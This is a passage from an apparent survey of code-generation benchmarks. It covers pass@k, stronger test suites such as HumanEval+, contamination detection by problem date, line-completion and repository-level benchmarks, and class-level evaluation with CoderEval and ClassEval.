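Suppose 5 out of 20 answers pass. Pass@1 is the share that passed, 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. For pass@10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten answers, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 3,003/184,756 = 0.98. Treating 0.25 as the exact chance of success would instead give 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup> = 0.94. This method's estimates are too low on average because it allows the same failed answer to be drawn more than once.

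Pass@1 measures results for a user who takes the first answer, while pass@10 assumes the user can get ten answers and reliably recognise a correct one. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer and 77.5% when such an oracle chose from 100 answers. It solved only 44.5% when the researchers instead chose the answer with the highest average probability per token. A user who can't check the answers would therefore miss most of the gain from generating 100 of them.

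Some users have a few tests of their own. Chen and colleagues imitated this on APPS by generating 1,000 answers per problem and keeping only those that passed the three examples in the problem statement. On introductory problems, this raised the success rate of a single answer from 4.1% to 22.8%. Larger values of k are still used for hard contests. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that at least one of eight attempts by its best model succeeded on 73.0% of the problems (pass@8) in five university programming contests from late 2025.

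Pass@1 and pass@10 together also show whether a model's failures are consistent. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. One solves the same half of the problems on every attempt, so its pass@10 is also 50%. The other has an even chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. Running tests and trying again would help a user far more with the second model.

Pass@k gives no credit for passing some of a problem's tests. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reported two scores for APPS. With P problems, where problem p has C<sub>p</sub> tests and the answer passes m<sub>p</sub> of them:

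$$\text{test case average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{m_p}{C_p}, \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = \frac{\text{problems with } m_p = C_p}{P}$$

Strict accuracy equals pass@1 with one answer per problem. GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues included the average share of tests passed because strict accuracy was so low that it could hide progress. But a program that always prints "NO" can pass half the tests of a yes-or-no problem without solving it. The two scores can also rank models differently. On interview problems, GPT-Neo passed more tests than the largest GPT-2 model (9.9% against 9.1%) but solved slightly fewer problems (0.57% against 0.70%).

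### What stronger tests changed

A unit test can only catch errors on the inputs it includes. HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's answer sorted the common elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python happens to return many small sets of small numbers in ascending order, so the answer passed all of HumanEval's tests. It fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

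Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks, to find this error. ChatGPT first generates about 30 difficult inputs per problem from the reference solution. The tool then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 problems, the researchers also wrote rules that exclude invalid inputs. An answer passes if it gives the same results as the reference solution on every input. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 or 775 tests per problem (the paper's tables differ), compared with fewer than ten in the original.

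Almost all the scores fell, which is solid evidence that the old tests were too weak. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so its failures doubled, and ChatGPT dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues also stress that two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT, but this change in ranking is not very robust. WizardCoder had been level with ChatGPT and came out ahead by two problems. The comparison also used only one answer per problem from each model, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled many answers instead, Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder was behind it on both versions.

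A few of the extra tests account for most of their effect. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets of the new tests in different ways and added them to the originals. With tests that covered the same branches of the reference solution as the full set, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. With tests chosen because they caught other models' wrong answers, it scored 78.7%, close to its score on the full set, with only about 14 tests per problem. High coverage is therefore a weak guarantee that tests will catch errors, since a test can run a faulty line without using an input that exposes the fault.

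Adding tests also requires a correct reference solution, because the reference supplies the expected results. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. More tests based on the faulty reference would have failed correct answers, so the researchers rewrote all 164 solutions.

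APPS shows how much weak tests can matter when scores are low. Hendrycks and colleagues checked all of GPT-Neo's accepted answers to problems with only two or three tests. On problems with two tests, 8 of 12 accepted answers were wrong, and on problems with three, 1 of 6 was wrong. They report an error rate below 1% because they divide by all the problems with that many tests, most of which the model failed. But GPT-Neo solved only about 56 of the 5,000 test problems. If the nine wrong answers are among those, they make up about a sixth of its successes.

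### Detecting contamination by date

Stronger tests don't help if a model has memorised the solution. Lai and colleagues measured the effect of memorisation with 20 exercises from a NumPy collection that people had copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex answered correctly 72.5% of the time. When the researchers reworded the exercises without changing their solutions, this fell to 50.8%. When they changed what the exercises asked for at the same difficulty, for example by replacing the minimum with the maximum, it fell to 23.6%, and in 36% of cases Codex still gave the solution to the original exercise. This is why more than half of the problems in DS-1000 are altered versions of the original questions.

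LiveCodeBench uses the release dates of contest problems instead. A model can't have trained on a problem that appeared after its training data ended, so Jain and colleagues compared each model's scores on problems from before and after that cutoff, or the model's release date if the cutoff was unknown.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its training data ended. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

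Two other results make it unlikely that the later problems were simply harder. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months. The affected models' scores also stayed fairly steady on AtCoder problems, which suggests that they had trained on LeetCode solutions in particular. LeetCode contributed only about 18 problems a month, too few to measure small effects, but a fall from 60% to nearly zero is too large to dismiss as noise.

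Jain and colleagues also compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Most commercial models and models without additional training did about equally well on both, but many open models with additional training did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. It may have seen HumanEval problems during training or practised on many similar exercises. The comparison can't show which, but either way the HumanEval+ score overstates how well the model handles other kinds of problems.

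Problem dates help rule out problems a model has seen in training only if researchers keep adding new ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) tested models on 454 problems from version 6 of LiveCodeBench, dated August 2024 to May 2025. A model with training data from after May 2025 could have seen all of them, leaving no later problems for comparison.

### Translation into other programming languages

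HumanEval and MBPP are in Python, but test-based scoring is fairly easy to adapt to other languages. MultiPL-E translates the signature, the docstring and the tests into 18 languages. It doesn't need to translate the reference solution, because the tests contain the expected results. Each translator is only about 200 lines of code. For MBPP, Cassano and colleagues also removed the tests from the prompt and added a signature, so the tests are hidden, as in HumanEval.

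On problems translated from Python, Codex did at least as well in several other languages as in Python, and models did particularly well in JavaScript. The translated problems were still designed for Python. A few can't be translated because they use types that have no equivalent in languages such as C++ and Rust.

Testing in several languages can also reveal different mistakes. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on complete programs in five languages. The models generally did worse in C and Rust than in Python, C++ and Java. Common errors included integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. Python's ordinary integers grow as needed, so a benchmark of plain Python functions would not reveal this weakness. The six models, which include GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the best available in 2026.

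### Which benchmarks still separate leading models

HumanEval and MBPP no longer distinguish between leading models. In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. By August 2026, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, leading models scored 95% or more on both benchmarks, and most of the remaining errors came from flaws in the data. A difference of two percentage points on HumanEval is about three problems, far fewer than the number of faulty reference solutions Liu and colleagues found.

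Models are also close to the maximum score on the ordinary version of LiveCodeBench. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports scores above 99% on its easy problems and above 90% on average. Harder collections have taken its place, including LiveCodeBench Pro, which draws on Codeforces and international student contests. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the best model initially solved 53% of LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems and none of its hard ones. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reported a score of 78.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on LiveCodeBench Pro. The two results may not cover the same mix of problems, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 69.6% on problems from the 2025 university contest and 56.8% on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school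 students.

*BenchEvolver* also describes a way to make old problems harder. A language model first changes the reference solution so that the original algorithm no longer works, then writes a new problem statement and tests to match. To check that these are consistent, the system writes a slow but simple solution from the statement alone and compares the results. It keeps a new problem only if the models under test do worse on it than on the original.

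LiveCodeBench-Plus has 91 problems, some made this way and others difficult originals. In June 2026, leading models scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on it. The method selects problems that certain models tend to fail, so a low score partly reflects the selection. LiveCodeBench-Plus is probably harder than LiveCodeBench Pro, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 78.2% on the latter, above this whole range. Stronger models have appeared since June, so the top score is probably higher now.

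The available results for APPS and DS-1000 mostly come from older models. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 71.1% of introductory and 23.3% of competition problems in APPS, using a method that has it revise its answers. *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 562 of the 1,000 problems in DS-1000. These scores can't show whether either benchmark would separate the best models of 2026. Top scores on BigCodeBench, which requires calls to many different libraries, were still only about 60% in *Vibe Coding*.

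### What isolated problems leave out

A HumanEval version of the library's late fee can't show whether a model would find an existing function for counting days, follow the project's way of storing money, or notice that a request doesn't mention a cap. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open code model, described HumanEval and MBPP as simple puzzles unlike most programmers' code. It noted that one older model slightly beat StarCoder on both benchmarks but did much worse on DS-1000. Skill at small functions may therefore not carry over even to short pieces of code that use software libraries, let alone to a whole project. *Vibe Coding* argues that incomplete specifications are far more common in practice than the complete ones in these benchmarks.

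These benchmarks also leave out maintenance, since nobody has to read or change the code after the tests have run. Nogueira and colleagues measured code quality separately, using properties such as length and the number of possible paths through the program. As problems got harder, the models solved far fewer of them, but the gap in quality between their code and human code did not grow in the same way. So test results are a poor substitute for measuring quality separately.

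Speed matters in some of these benchmarks because contest problems usually have time limits, so a correct but slow program can fail. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds per test on APPS. Codex solved 3.7% of interview-level problems within that limit when given 1,000 attempts at each. Counting programs that timed out on some tests but passed the rest would have raised this to 7.9%. HumanEval's inputs are small, so they rarely expose slow programs.

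None of these benchmarks scores security. Chen and colleagues ran all generated code in an isolated environment to protect their computers and data, but an insecure function still passed if its output was right.

The main argument for isolated problems is practical. Nogueira and colleagues say a good benchmark should be, among other things, quick, easy to install, repeatable and representative of real use. Isolated problems do well on all but the last. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* averaged its final contest results over 1,000 runs, which would be very expensive if each run involved a large repository. Low cost also makes these problems useful for comparing training methods, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) still does with APPS and LiveCodeBench.

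Failures are also easier to explain. In problem 136, a reader can trace the error to one line without wondering whether the model opened the wrong file or misread an issue. Researchers can also change one feature of a problem at a time. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks from simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase" and found that each additional step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. This experiment would be much harder to interpret in a project with thousands of other lines.

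Saturated benchmarks still have some use. *Vibe Coding* argues that near-perfect scores on HumanEval and MBPP show that writing short, self-contained code from a complete description is no longer the main obstacle for leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, suggests keeping saturated benchmarks as coarse filters. A new model that scores 60% on HumanEval probably has a serious weakness, but the difference between 96% and 97% is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

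## Completing lines and blocks inside existing code

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench describe each task in English, but a code editor's completion feature usually has no such description. It uses the surrounding code to predict what the programmer is about to type and shows the prediction at the cursor, where the programmer can accept it or keep typing.

Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, distinguish two forms of this task. In left-to-right completion, the model sees only the code before the cursor. In gap filling, also known as fill-in-the-middle, it sees the code on both sides, which is closer to how people edit existing files. The library's late fee shows the difference:

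```python
def late_fee(due, returned):
    days_late = max(0, (returned - due).days)
    # (cursor here)
    return min(fee, MAX_FEE)
```

Because of the last line, the completion has to set a variable named `fee`, as in `fee = days_late * DAILY_FEE`. Without that line, a model could finish the function with `return min(MAX_FEE, days_late * DAILY_FEE)`.

Most language models write from left to right, so they need special training to fill gaps. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut training documents into three pieces at random, moved the middle piece to the end and marked where each piece began. A model trained on these documents learns to write the middle after reading both sides. They trained eight models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with half of the documents rearranged, and the models became no worse at ordinary left-to-right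 writing.

A benchmark designer makes a completion task by deleting some code from a finished file and having the model restore it. The deleted code is the reference solution, so nobody has to write a description or an answer, and a program can produce thousands of tasks.

### Code deleted from a single file

The line-completion task in *CodeXGLUE* (2021) has 10,000 Python and 3,000 Java examples, each from a different file on GitHub. The designers picked the line at random but always gave the model at least 15% of the file. They also removed all comments and emptied long strings, so the model had less information about the programmer's intentions than an editor would give it. In one example, the prompt breaks off partway through a loop header and the model has to add `enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`. The average Python answer has fewer than seven tokens.

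The best model in the original comparison restored 39.7% of the Python lines and 26.4% of the Java lines exactly, with edit similarities of 69.8 and 63.0. *UniXcoder* (2022) reported exact matches of 43.1% and 32.9% for a new model, also called UniXcoder. It listed GPT-2 at 41.7% in Python, while CodeXGLUE had given 38.6%. That 3.1-point gap between two results for the same model is larger than the 1.4-point gap between UniXcoder and GPT-2 in the newer table, so small differences between papers mean little on this task.

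HumanEval-Infilling deletes code from HumanEval's reference solutions and scores the completed function with HumanEval's unit tests. It has 1,033 tasks with one missing line, 5,815 with several consecutive missing lines, and 1,640 where the gap can begin and end anywhere, even in the middle of a word. The model might have to supply only part of the expression in `return sorted(list(set(l)))`.

The prompt's format can affect scores on these random gaps. *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced a family of open code models, reports that its models did significantly worse when the code after the gap came first in the prompt. The evaluation did not include the special handling this format needs when a gap starts in the middle of a word.

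Bavarian and colleagues also found that changes to the training method often had almost no effect on how well a model predicted each token of the deleted text, but a large effect on how many gaps it filled with code that passed the tests. The tests came from HumanEval, so they have the same limits.

### Lines that depend on other files

In a real project, the right completion often uses a name that another file defines. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) finds such lines by reading each file's import statements, which list the code the file uses from elsewhere, and then looking for lines that use that code. The model has to predict one of these lines from the relevant definitions in other files, the import statements and up to 30 lines of code before the gap.

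RepoBench tests whether a model can fill in a missing line of code in three settings. In the hardest, the missing line is the first in its file to use a piece of imported code, so the file has no earlier example to copy. In an easier setting, the missing line is a later use of that code. In the third, the line doesn't depend on any other file, which tests whether extra code from other files distracts the model. RepoBench scores all three settings by exact match and edit similarity. To reduce contamination, it takes its test files from projects created between February and August 2023, after the cutoff of a widely used collection of training code.

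Another part of RepoBench tests whether a system can find the right definition. With ten or more candidates, random choice found it in 6.4% of the hardest Python cases, and the best search method found it in 17.7%. In Java the figures were 5.6% and 10.8%. So in 2023, a code editor could easily have failed to retrieve the right definition, even if its model could have used it.

*CrossCodeEval* (2023) contains line-completion tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. It uses automatic code analysis to find places where the answer depends on another file. It compares the whole line with the reference and separately checks whether the model used the right names for functions and variables.

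The gains from supplying other files can be very large. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Call Grep*, tested two recent models on CrossCodeEval's 2,665 Python tasks. The table gives the percentage of exact matches:

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 15.6 | 17.5 |
| Snippets sharing words with the current code | 25.0 | 27.2 |
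| Snippets from a trained search model | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Results of text searches that the model wrote | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| The same searches, with better ranking and merging | 42.3 | 44.6 |

For the text searches, the model reads the code before the cursor and writes about ten search commands, usually for the names of classes, functions or variables. A standard search tool runs them over the project, and the best matches go into the prompt. In one case, a card game's code calls a method of `self.deck`, and the `Deck` class is in another file. A more complex method that analyses dependencies in the code ranked the class ninth and cut off part of it, while a search for "Deck" found it directly.

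These gains are probably larger than someone using a code editor would see on average, because CrossCodeEval includes only lines that need information from another file. The benchmark dates from 2023, so both models could have trained on its projects, but their low scores without other files suggest that they hadn't memorised most of the answers. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a gain of over 10% in every setting on RepoEval, which tests the completion of lines, function calls and function bodies. Its system alternates between searching the project and drafting the completion.

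An exact match is nearly always a correct line, so 42.3% is roughly a minimum for how often DeepSeek's model was right. It is unknown how many of the other completions would have worked. With the basic text searches, the model used exactly the right set of names in 48.3% of cases but matched the whole line in only 38.6%. Some of the completions that had the right names but didn't match may be correct lines written differently, while others may have a wrong operator.

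*ExecRepoBench* (2024) settles such cases by running the completed code. It has about 1,200 tasks from active Python projects. It uses a file's syntax tree to remove complete units of code at several levels, rather than arbitrary stretches of text. Execution limits the number of tasks because every project has to be installed and working. By comparison, RepoBench's larger Python completion set has 36,000 tasks. *Repoformer* (2024) reported exact match and edit similarity as well as the share of completions that passed unit tests.

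### Tasks based on what programmers do

Deleting a random line treats every position in a file as equally important, although programmers may want help mainly in certain places. *DevBench* chooses its tasks from usage data instead. (An unrelated benchmark from 2024 has the same name.) Its designers, most of them at Microsoft, analysed internal records of more than a billion completions, which include the surrounding code and whether the programmer accepted, rejected or edited the suggestion. From samples of these they identified common and difficult situations and sorted them into six categories:

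| Category | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API usage | Use library or language features correctly | Take slices of a C# array, counting from the end |
| Code purpose | Follow the logic of the existing code | Activate a subscription using the class's own check on allowed changes |
| Code and natural language | Turn a comment into code, or code into a comment | Write a Java method from its documentation |
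| Low context | Manage with 10 to 20 lines in total | Build a JavaScript object that tests whether a number is in a range |
| Pattern matching | Extend a pattern without copying it blindly | Produce overlapping sections of a list, after two functions that produce separate ones |
| Syntax completion | Write complex, nested syntax | Adapt a C++ template to a particular type |

The designers could not publish users' code because of privacy rules, so they had language models write artificial examples of each situation. For the revised benchmark, three models produced 2,052 candidate tasks. The designers removed those that didn't run, resembled tasks in older benchmarks or failed a review by two people, which left 1,800. Outsiders can't check how well these tasks represent real use because the usage records are private.

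*DevBench* scores completions in three ways. It runs hidden tests to calculate pass@1 from five attempts per task. It also measures each completion's similarity to the reference, both by the tokens they share and by whether their first lines are identical. Another language model then rates each completion from 0 to 5 for relevance and from 0 to 5 for helpfulness.

The best pass@1 score fell from 84.8% in the first version, by Claude 4 Sonnet, to 43.5% in the revised version, by the newer GPT-5.5. The score fell because the benchmark changed. The revised instructions for writing tasks asked for completions that depend on at least two details of the surrounding code, and for at least one test of a special case that no comment mentions. In the first version, models could also read the tests for Java, C# and C++, which were in the code after the gap.

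Testing behavior that the comments leave out can catch careless code, but it can also wrongly reject code. In one task, a function transfers money between bank accounts. The comments say that a transfer over the daily limit should give `daily_limit_exceeded`, and the transfer record has a status field and an optional reason field. The reference solution writes "failed" as the status and puts `daily_limit_exceeded` in the reason field. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did the same. The other eight models put the specific error in the status field. *DevBench* counts this as a mistake on the grounds that the status can only be "completed" or "failed". But the printed code allows any text as the status, and the reference solution itself writes "success" for a transfer that works, so the other models' reading seems reasonable.

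The three kinds of score rank the models very differently. The table shows five of the nine models in the revised version. Apart from the C# column, the figures are averages over the six languages or, for similarity, the six categories:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1 in C# | Token similarity (0–1) | Judge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 33.7% | 0.58 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 43.7% | 0.69 | 7.7 |
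| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.6% | 9.9% | 0.53 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 38.6% | 0.69 | 9.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 0.0% | 0.58 | 9.2 |

Mistral's model got the highest marks from the judge but passed far fewer tests than GPT-5.5. None of its C# completions passed, yet the judge gave them an average of 9.26. The model solved 40.1% of the C++ tasks, so a recurring formatting error or a fault in how the scorer assembled the program seems more likely than a complete inability to write C#. Claude Opus 4.7 may have had a similar problem with C#, as its other scores were between 41.5% and 54.1%. Without C#, it would rank first with 46.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 45.4%.

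The judge's scores are hard to trust. It gave DeepSeek's model 9.75 in C# and 5.42 in JavaScript, although the model's pass rates in the two languages were similar (43.7% and 45.5%). The designers had adjusted the judge's instructions using programmers' reactions to 10,000 real suggestions, then compared its scores with those of three human graders on 450 completions. The judge and the graders differed by more than two points in only 50 cases (11%), and in 19 of those the judge had missed a small logical error. But this comparison can only show that the judge agrees with people who rate code for relevance and helpfulness, not that the code runs.

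The similarity scores have the same weaknesses as in other benchmarks. One completion by DeepSeek's model passed every test but scored only 0.12 for similarity because it used six text replacements where the reference code has a loop.

In one C++ task in *DevBench*, the code after the gap calls a function that doesn't exist yet, so the model has to finish the current function and then write the missing one. GPT-5.5 did both, while the other eight models finished only the current function, and their programs failed to compile. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so 43.5% is no longer a good estimate of the best models' performance.

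### Whether better scores help programmers

Researchers have much more often measured how well tools restore code than how well they help programmers. Borst and Sobernig found in their review that user studies of code-recommendation tools, in a laboratory or at work, were rare compared with automatic evaluations. User studies cost more, include fewer tasks and are difficult to repeat.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with better benchmark scores make people more productive. Its 243 participants worked on programming tasks in a web editor, where one of seven language models offered help either as completions at the cursor or in a chat window. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of evaluation methods, describe a version that randomly assigned 213 participants to one of three completion models, one of three chat models or a control group with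 no model. The completion models were two sizes of Code Llama and a version of GPT-3.5.

In both completion and chat, participants were more productive with models that had better benchmark scores, but the gains were not in proportion to the scores. A company choosing between two models could therefore expect some benefit from the one with a clearly higher score, but it couldn't predict the size of the benefit from the difference in scores. The Code Llama and GPT-3.5 models were much weaker than those of 2026, and the researchers set the tasks, so the result may not hold for people working on their own projects with current tools.

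*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,604 votes on completions from ten models, cast by programmers using its coding assistant during their own work. The resulting ranking differed from those of fixed benchmarks and from rankings based on votes in chat windows. The study attributes this at least partly to people using an assistant in an editor for different kinds of tasks than those in benchmarks.

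The two findings are compatible, because a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones and still rank models of similar strength in the wrong order. Votes are also limited, because programmers usually pick a suggestion before running it. They choose the completion that looks better at the time, so a plausible line with a hidden error can win.

Companies that make completion tools can also track acceptance, the share of suggestions that users take. Acceptance is easy to record but hard to compare between tools. A tool that makes suggestions only when it is very likely to be right will have a high acceptance rate, even if it helps little over a whole day. Programmers may also accept a suggestion because correcting it is quicker than typing from scratch. The records behind *DevBench* are more informative because they distinguish suggestions that users kept unchanged from those they edited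 after accepting. But the benchmark uses these reactions only to choose its tasks and adjust its judge. It doesn't report how often people accepted each model's suggestions, or how much of the accepted code was still there a week later.

### What restoring deleted code leaves out

A finished file with one line deleted is tidier than a file that somebody is still editing, and the rest of its code was written to fit the missing line. For example, RepoBench's prompts include all of a file's import statements, even one that the programmer added only for the line the model has to predict. Someone typing that line might not have added the import yet. Code in the middle of an edit may also have unclosed brackets, half-renamed variables or two versions of the same function.

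Making tasks by deleting code also means that every task has something missing. In an editor, it is sometimes best to suggest nothing, because the programmer has finished the line or is about to do something that can't be predicted from the code. Exact match and pass@1 give both a wrong completion and an empty one a score of zero, although a wrong one can distract the programmer or introduce a bug. A model that always suggests something therefore scores no lower than one that suggests nothing when its confidence is low.

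All of these benchmarks also specify where the model writes. If a programmer renames `late_fee`, the next step is to update every line that calls it, perhaps in several files. Some editors now suggest such edits away from the cursor. A restoration task can't test this because the model can only add code in one place, not change or delete existing code.

Speed matters much more for completion than for most other coding tasks. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that developers expect a suggestion within half a second and find delays of more than two seconds unacceptable. In a Java project with 754,000 lines, two established methods of searching the project took over 50 seconds for a single completion, while plain text search took 1.45 seconds. Even 1.45 seconds is too slow for many users, and it appears to exclude the time the model needs to write the search commands.

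A longer prompt adds to the delay because the model has to process it before it can write anything. *CoRoVA* (Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues, 2026) shortens the prompt by compressing each retrieved piece of code into a single vector that takes up the space of one token. This cut the wait for the first token by 20% to 38% compared with supplying the full text. Exact match does not measure speed, so a ranking based on it alone would place a slow system that gets slightly more lines right above a fast one that people would actually use.

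### Why similarity scoring persists

Most benchmarks of standalone functions now score code by running it rather than by measuring its similarity to a reference, but line-completion benchmarks have not made this change, mainly because running the code still takes more work. In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues kept RepoBench's original similarity scores to avoid building every project. They ran tests for their gap-filling tasks, which came from small self-contained programs.

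One argument for scoring by similarity is that it is fairer inside a project than elsewhere, because the prompt shows which names and conventions a good completion should follow. This is convincing for a function defined in another file, which the model has to call by its real name, but less so for a new local variable, where `fee` and `amount` may be equally good. *CodeXGLUE* uses edit similarity because it reflects how much work a correction needs, but a single wrong character can take an hour to find even if it is quick to fix.

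The choice of score can also affect what models learn. Cherniuk and colleagues describe exact match and edit similarity as the measures relevant to developers. They use the sum of the two as a reward in training, which teaches the model to reproduce the line that one programmer happened to write.

### Completion and coding agents

It is unclear how far coding agents have reduced the use of completion. In September 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues still called completion one of the most widely used applications of language models in software development. They cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, but this figure doesn't separate completion from chat or agents. Developers who hand whole changes to an agent may rarely use completion, unless they correct the agent's code by hand, in which case they may still use it every day.

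Completion methods have started to overlap with those of agents. The text searches that worked so well on CrossCodeEval resemble how agents such as Claude Code search a project. An agent can search repeatedly before it answers, whereas a completion tool has about half a second. *DevBench* warns that its results may not apply to models working as agents, so a low completion score is weak evidence that a model would be a poor agent.

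## Writing classes and functions that depend on surrounding code

A function written for an existing project often has to use code that its docstring doesn't mention. For example, the library program might already have a `days_late` function that skips days when the library is closed.

In *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed the 100 most popular projects on GitHub in both Python and Java. They found that more than 70% of the functions depended on code beyond the language's built-in features and standard library.

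### CoderEval's six levels of dependence

CoderEval has 230 Python functions from 43 projects and 230 Java functions from 10 projects. It sorts them by how much has to be present for the function to run. The examples below come from the library program:

| Level | What the function needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Built-in features only | Return `min(1000, 25 * days)` |
| Slib-runnable | The standard library | Read a due date from text with `datetime` |
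| Plib-runnable | A public library that has to be installed | Download a list of holidays with `requests` |
| Class-runnable | Other code in the same class | Call `self.days_late(today)` |
| File-runnable | Code elsewhere in the same file | Use `DAILY_FEE`, set at the top of the file |
| Project-runnable | Code in another file of the project | Call `add_charge` from `receipts.py` |

The most distant code a function needs determines its level, so a project-runnable function may also use its own class and a public library. Yu and colleagues call the first two levels standalone and the other four non-standalone.

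They tested three models, of which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) was the strongest. The number of functions at each level follows from the percentages in their results:

| Level | Python functions | ChatGPT pass@1 | Java functions | ChatGPT pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 35 | 52.3% | 55 | 61.8% |
| Slib-runnable | 28 | 15.4% | 25 | 71.6% |
| Plib-runnable | 21 | 21.4% | 6 with file-runnable | 0% |
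| Class-runnable | 55 | 8.7% | 100 | 22.4% |
| File-runnable | 68 | 21.0% | 6 with plib-runnable | 0% |
| Project-runnable | 23 | 9.6% | 44 | 16.1% |

ChatGPT did much better on standalone functions than on the rest, scoring 35.9% against 15.5% in Python and 64.9% against 19.7% in Java. The levels describe how far a function's dependencies reach, but scores don't fall steadily from one level to the next. In Python, ChatGPT did worse on functions that need only the standard library than on those that need other code in the same file, so other things also affect difficulty.

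The models received only the signature and docstring. A project-runnable function may call a helper that the docstring doesn't mention, so a model could fail because it couldn't guess the helper's name. These results show that missing context hurts performance, but they don't measure how well the models would have used it. Yu and colleagues also left out functions that refer to ten or more outside names, which removed some of the hardest cases.

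Later papers describe CoderEval differently. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 84 of the Python functions as self-contained, 123 as file-level and 23 as repository-level. The self-contained group includes the 21 functions that need a public library, which Yu and colleagues count as non-standalone. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists CoderEval as a class-level benchmark, although each of its tasks asks for a single function. The original paper's text gives the share of Python functions that are file-runnable as 84%, but its results imply 30%.

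### ClassEval and three ways to write a class

In ClassEval, a model writes a complete class, so most of the context a method depends on is code the model also writes. Du and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours writing the benchmark's 100 Python classes by hand to keep them out of training data. The classes have 412 methods, and about 76% of them use another method of the class or one of its fields (values stored in the object).

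One task is to write a vending machine class whose constructor sets up the inventory and the balance. The description of `purchase_item` gives an example in which a customer with a balance of 1.25 buys a Coke at that price. The method returns the new balance, 0, and the stock falls from ten to nine.

ClassEval has two kinds of tests. Method tests set the fields directly, call one method, and check its result and often the fields it should have changed. Class tests call several methods in turn, for example to insert a coin, buy a drink and restock a vending machine. A class is correct only if it passes every test of both kinds.

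All the models that Du and colleagues tested solved a smaller share of classes than of HumanEval functions. These are the results for four of them, with one answer per task and each model's best way of generating a class:

| Model | HumanEval functions | ClassEval methods | ClassEval classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11.0% |
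| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10.0% |

Part of this drop comes from requiring every method in a class to be correct. If a model has an 85.4% chance of getting each method right, independently of the others, it will get all four methods of a typical class right only 53% of the time. Scores for single methods are better evidence that dependent code is harder. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and WizardCoder scored lower on ClassEval's methods than on HumanEval. SantaCoder and two other small models scored higher, although Du and colleagues say that every model's score fell. WizardCoder's large lead over SantaCoder on HumanEval nearly disappeared on whole classes, so a ranking on standalone functions may not hold for classes.

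Du and colleagues compared three ways of generating a class:

- **Holistic:** the model writes the whole class at once from the skeleton.
- **Incremental:** it writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written.
- **Compositional:** it writes each method separately, seeing only the signatures of the others, and a program then assembles the class.

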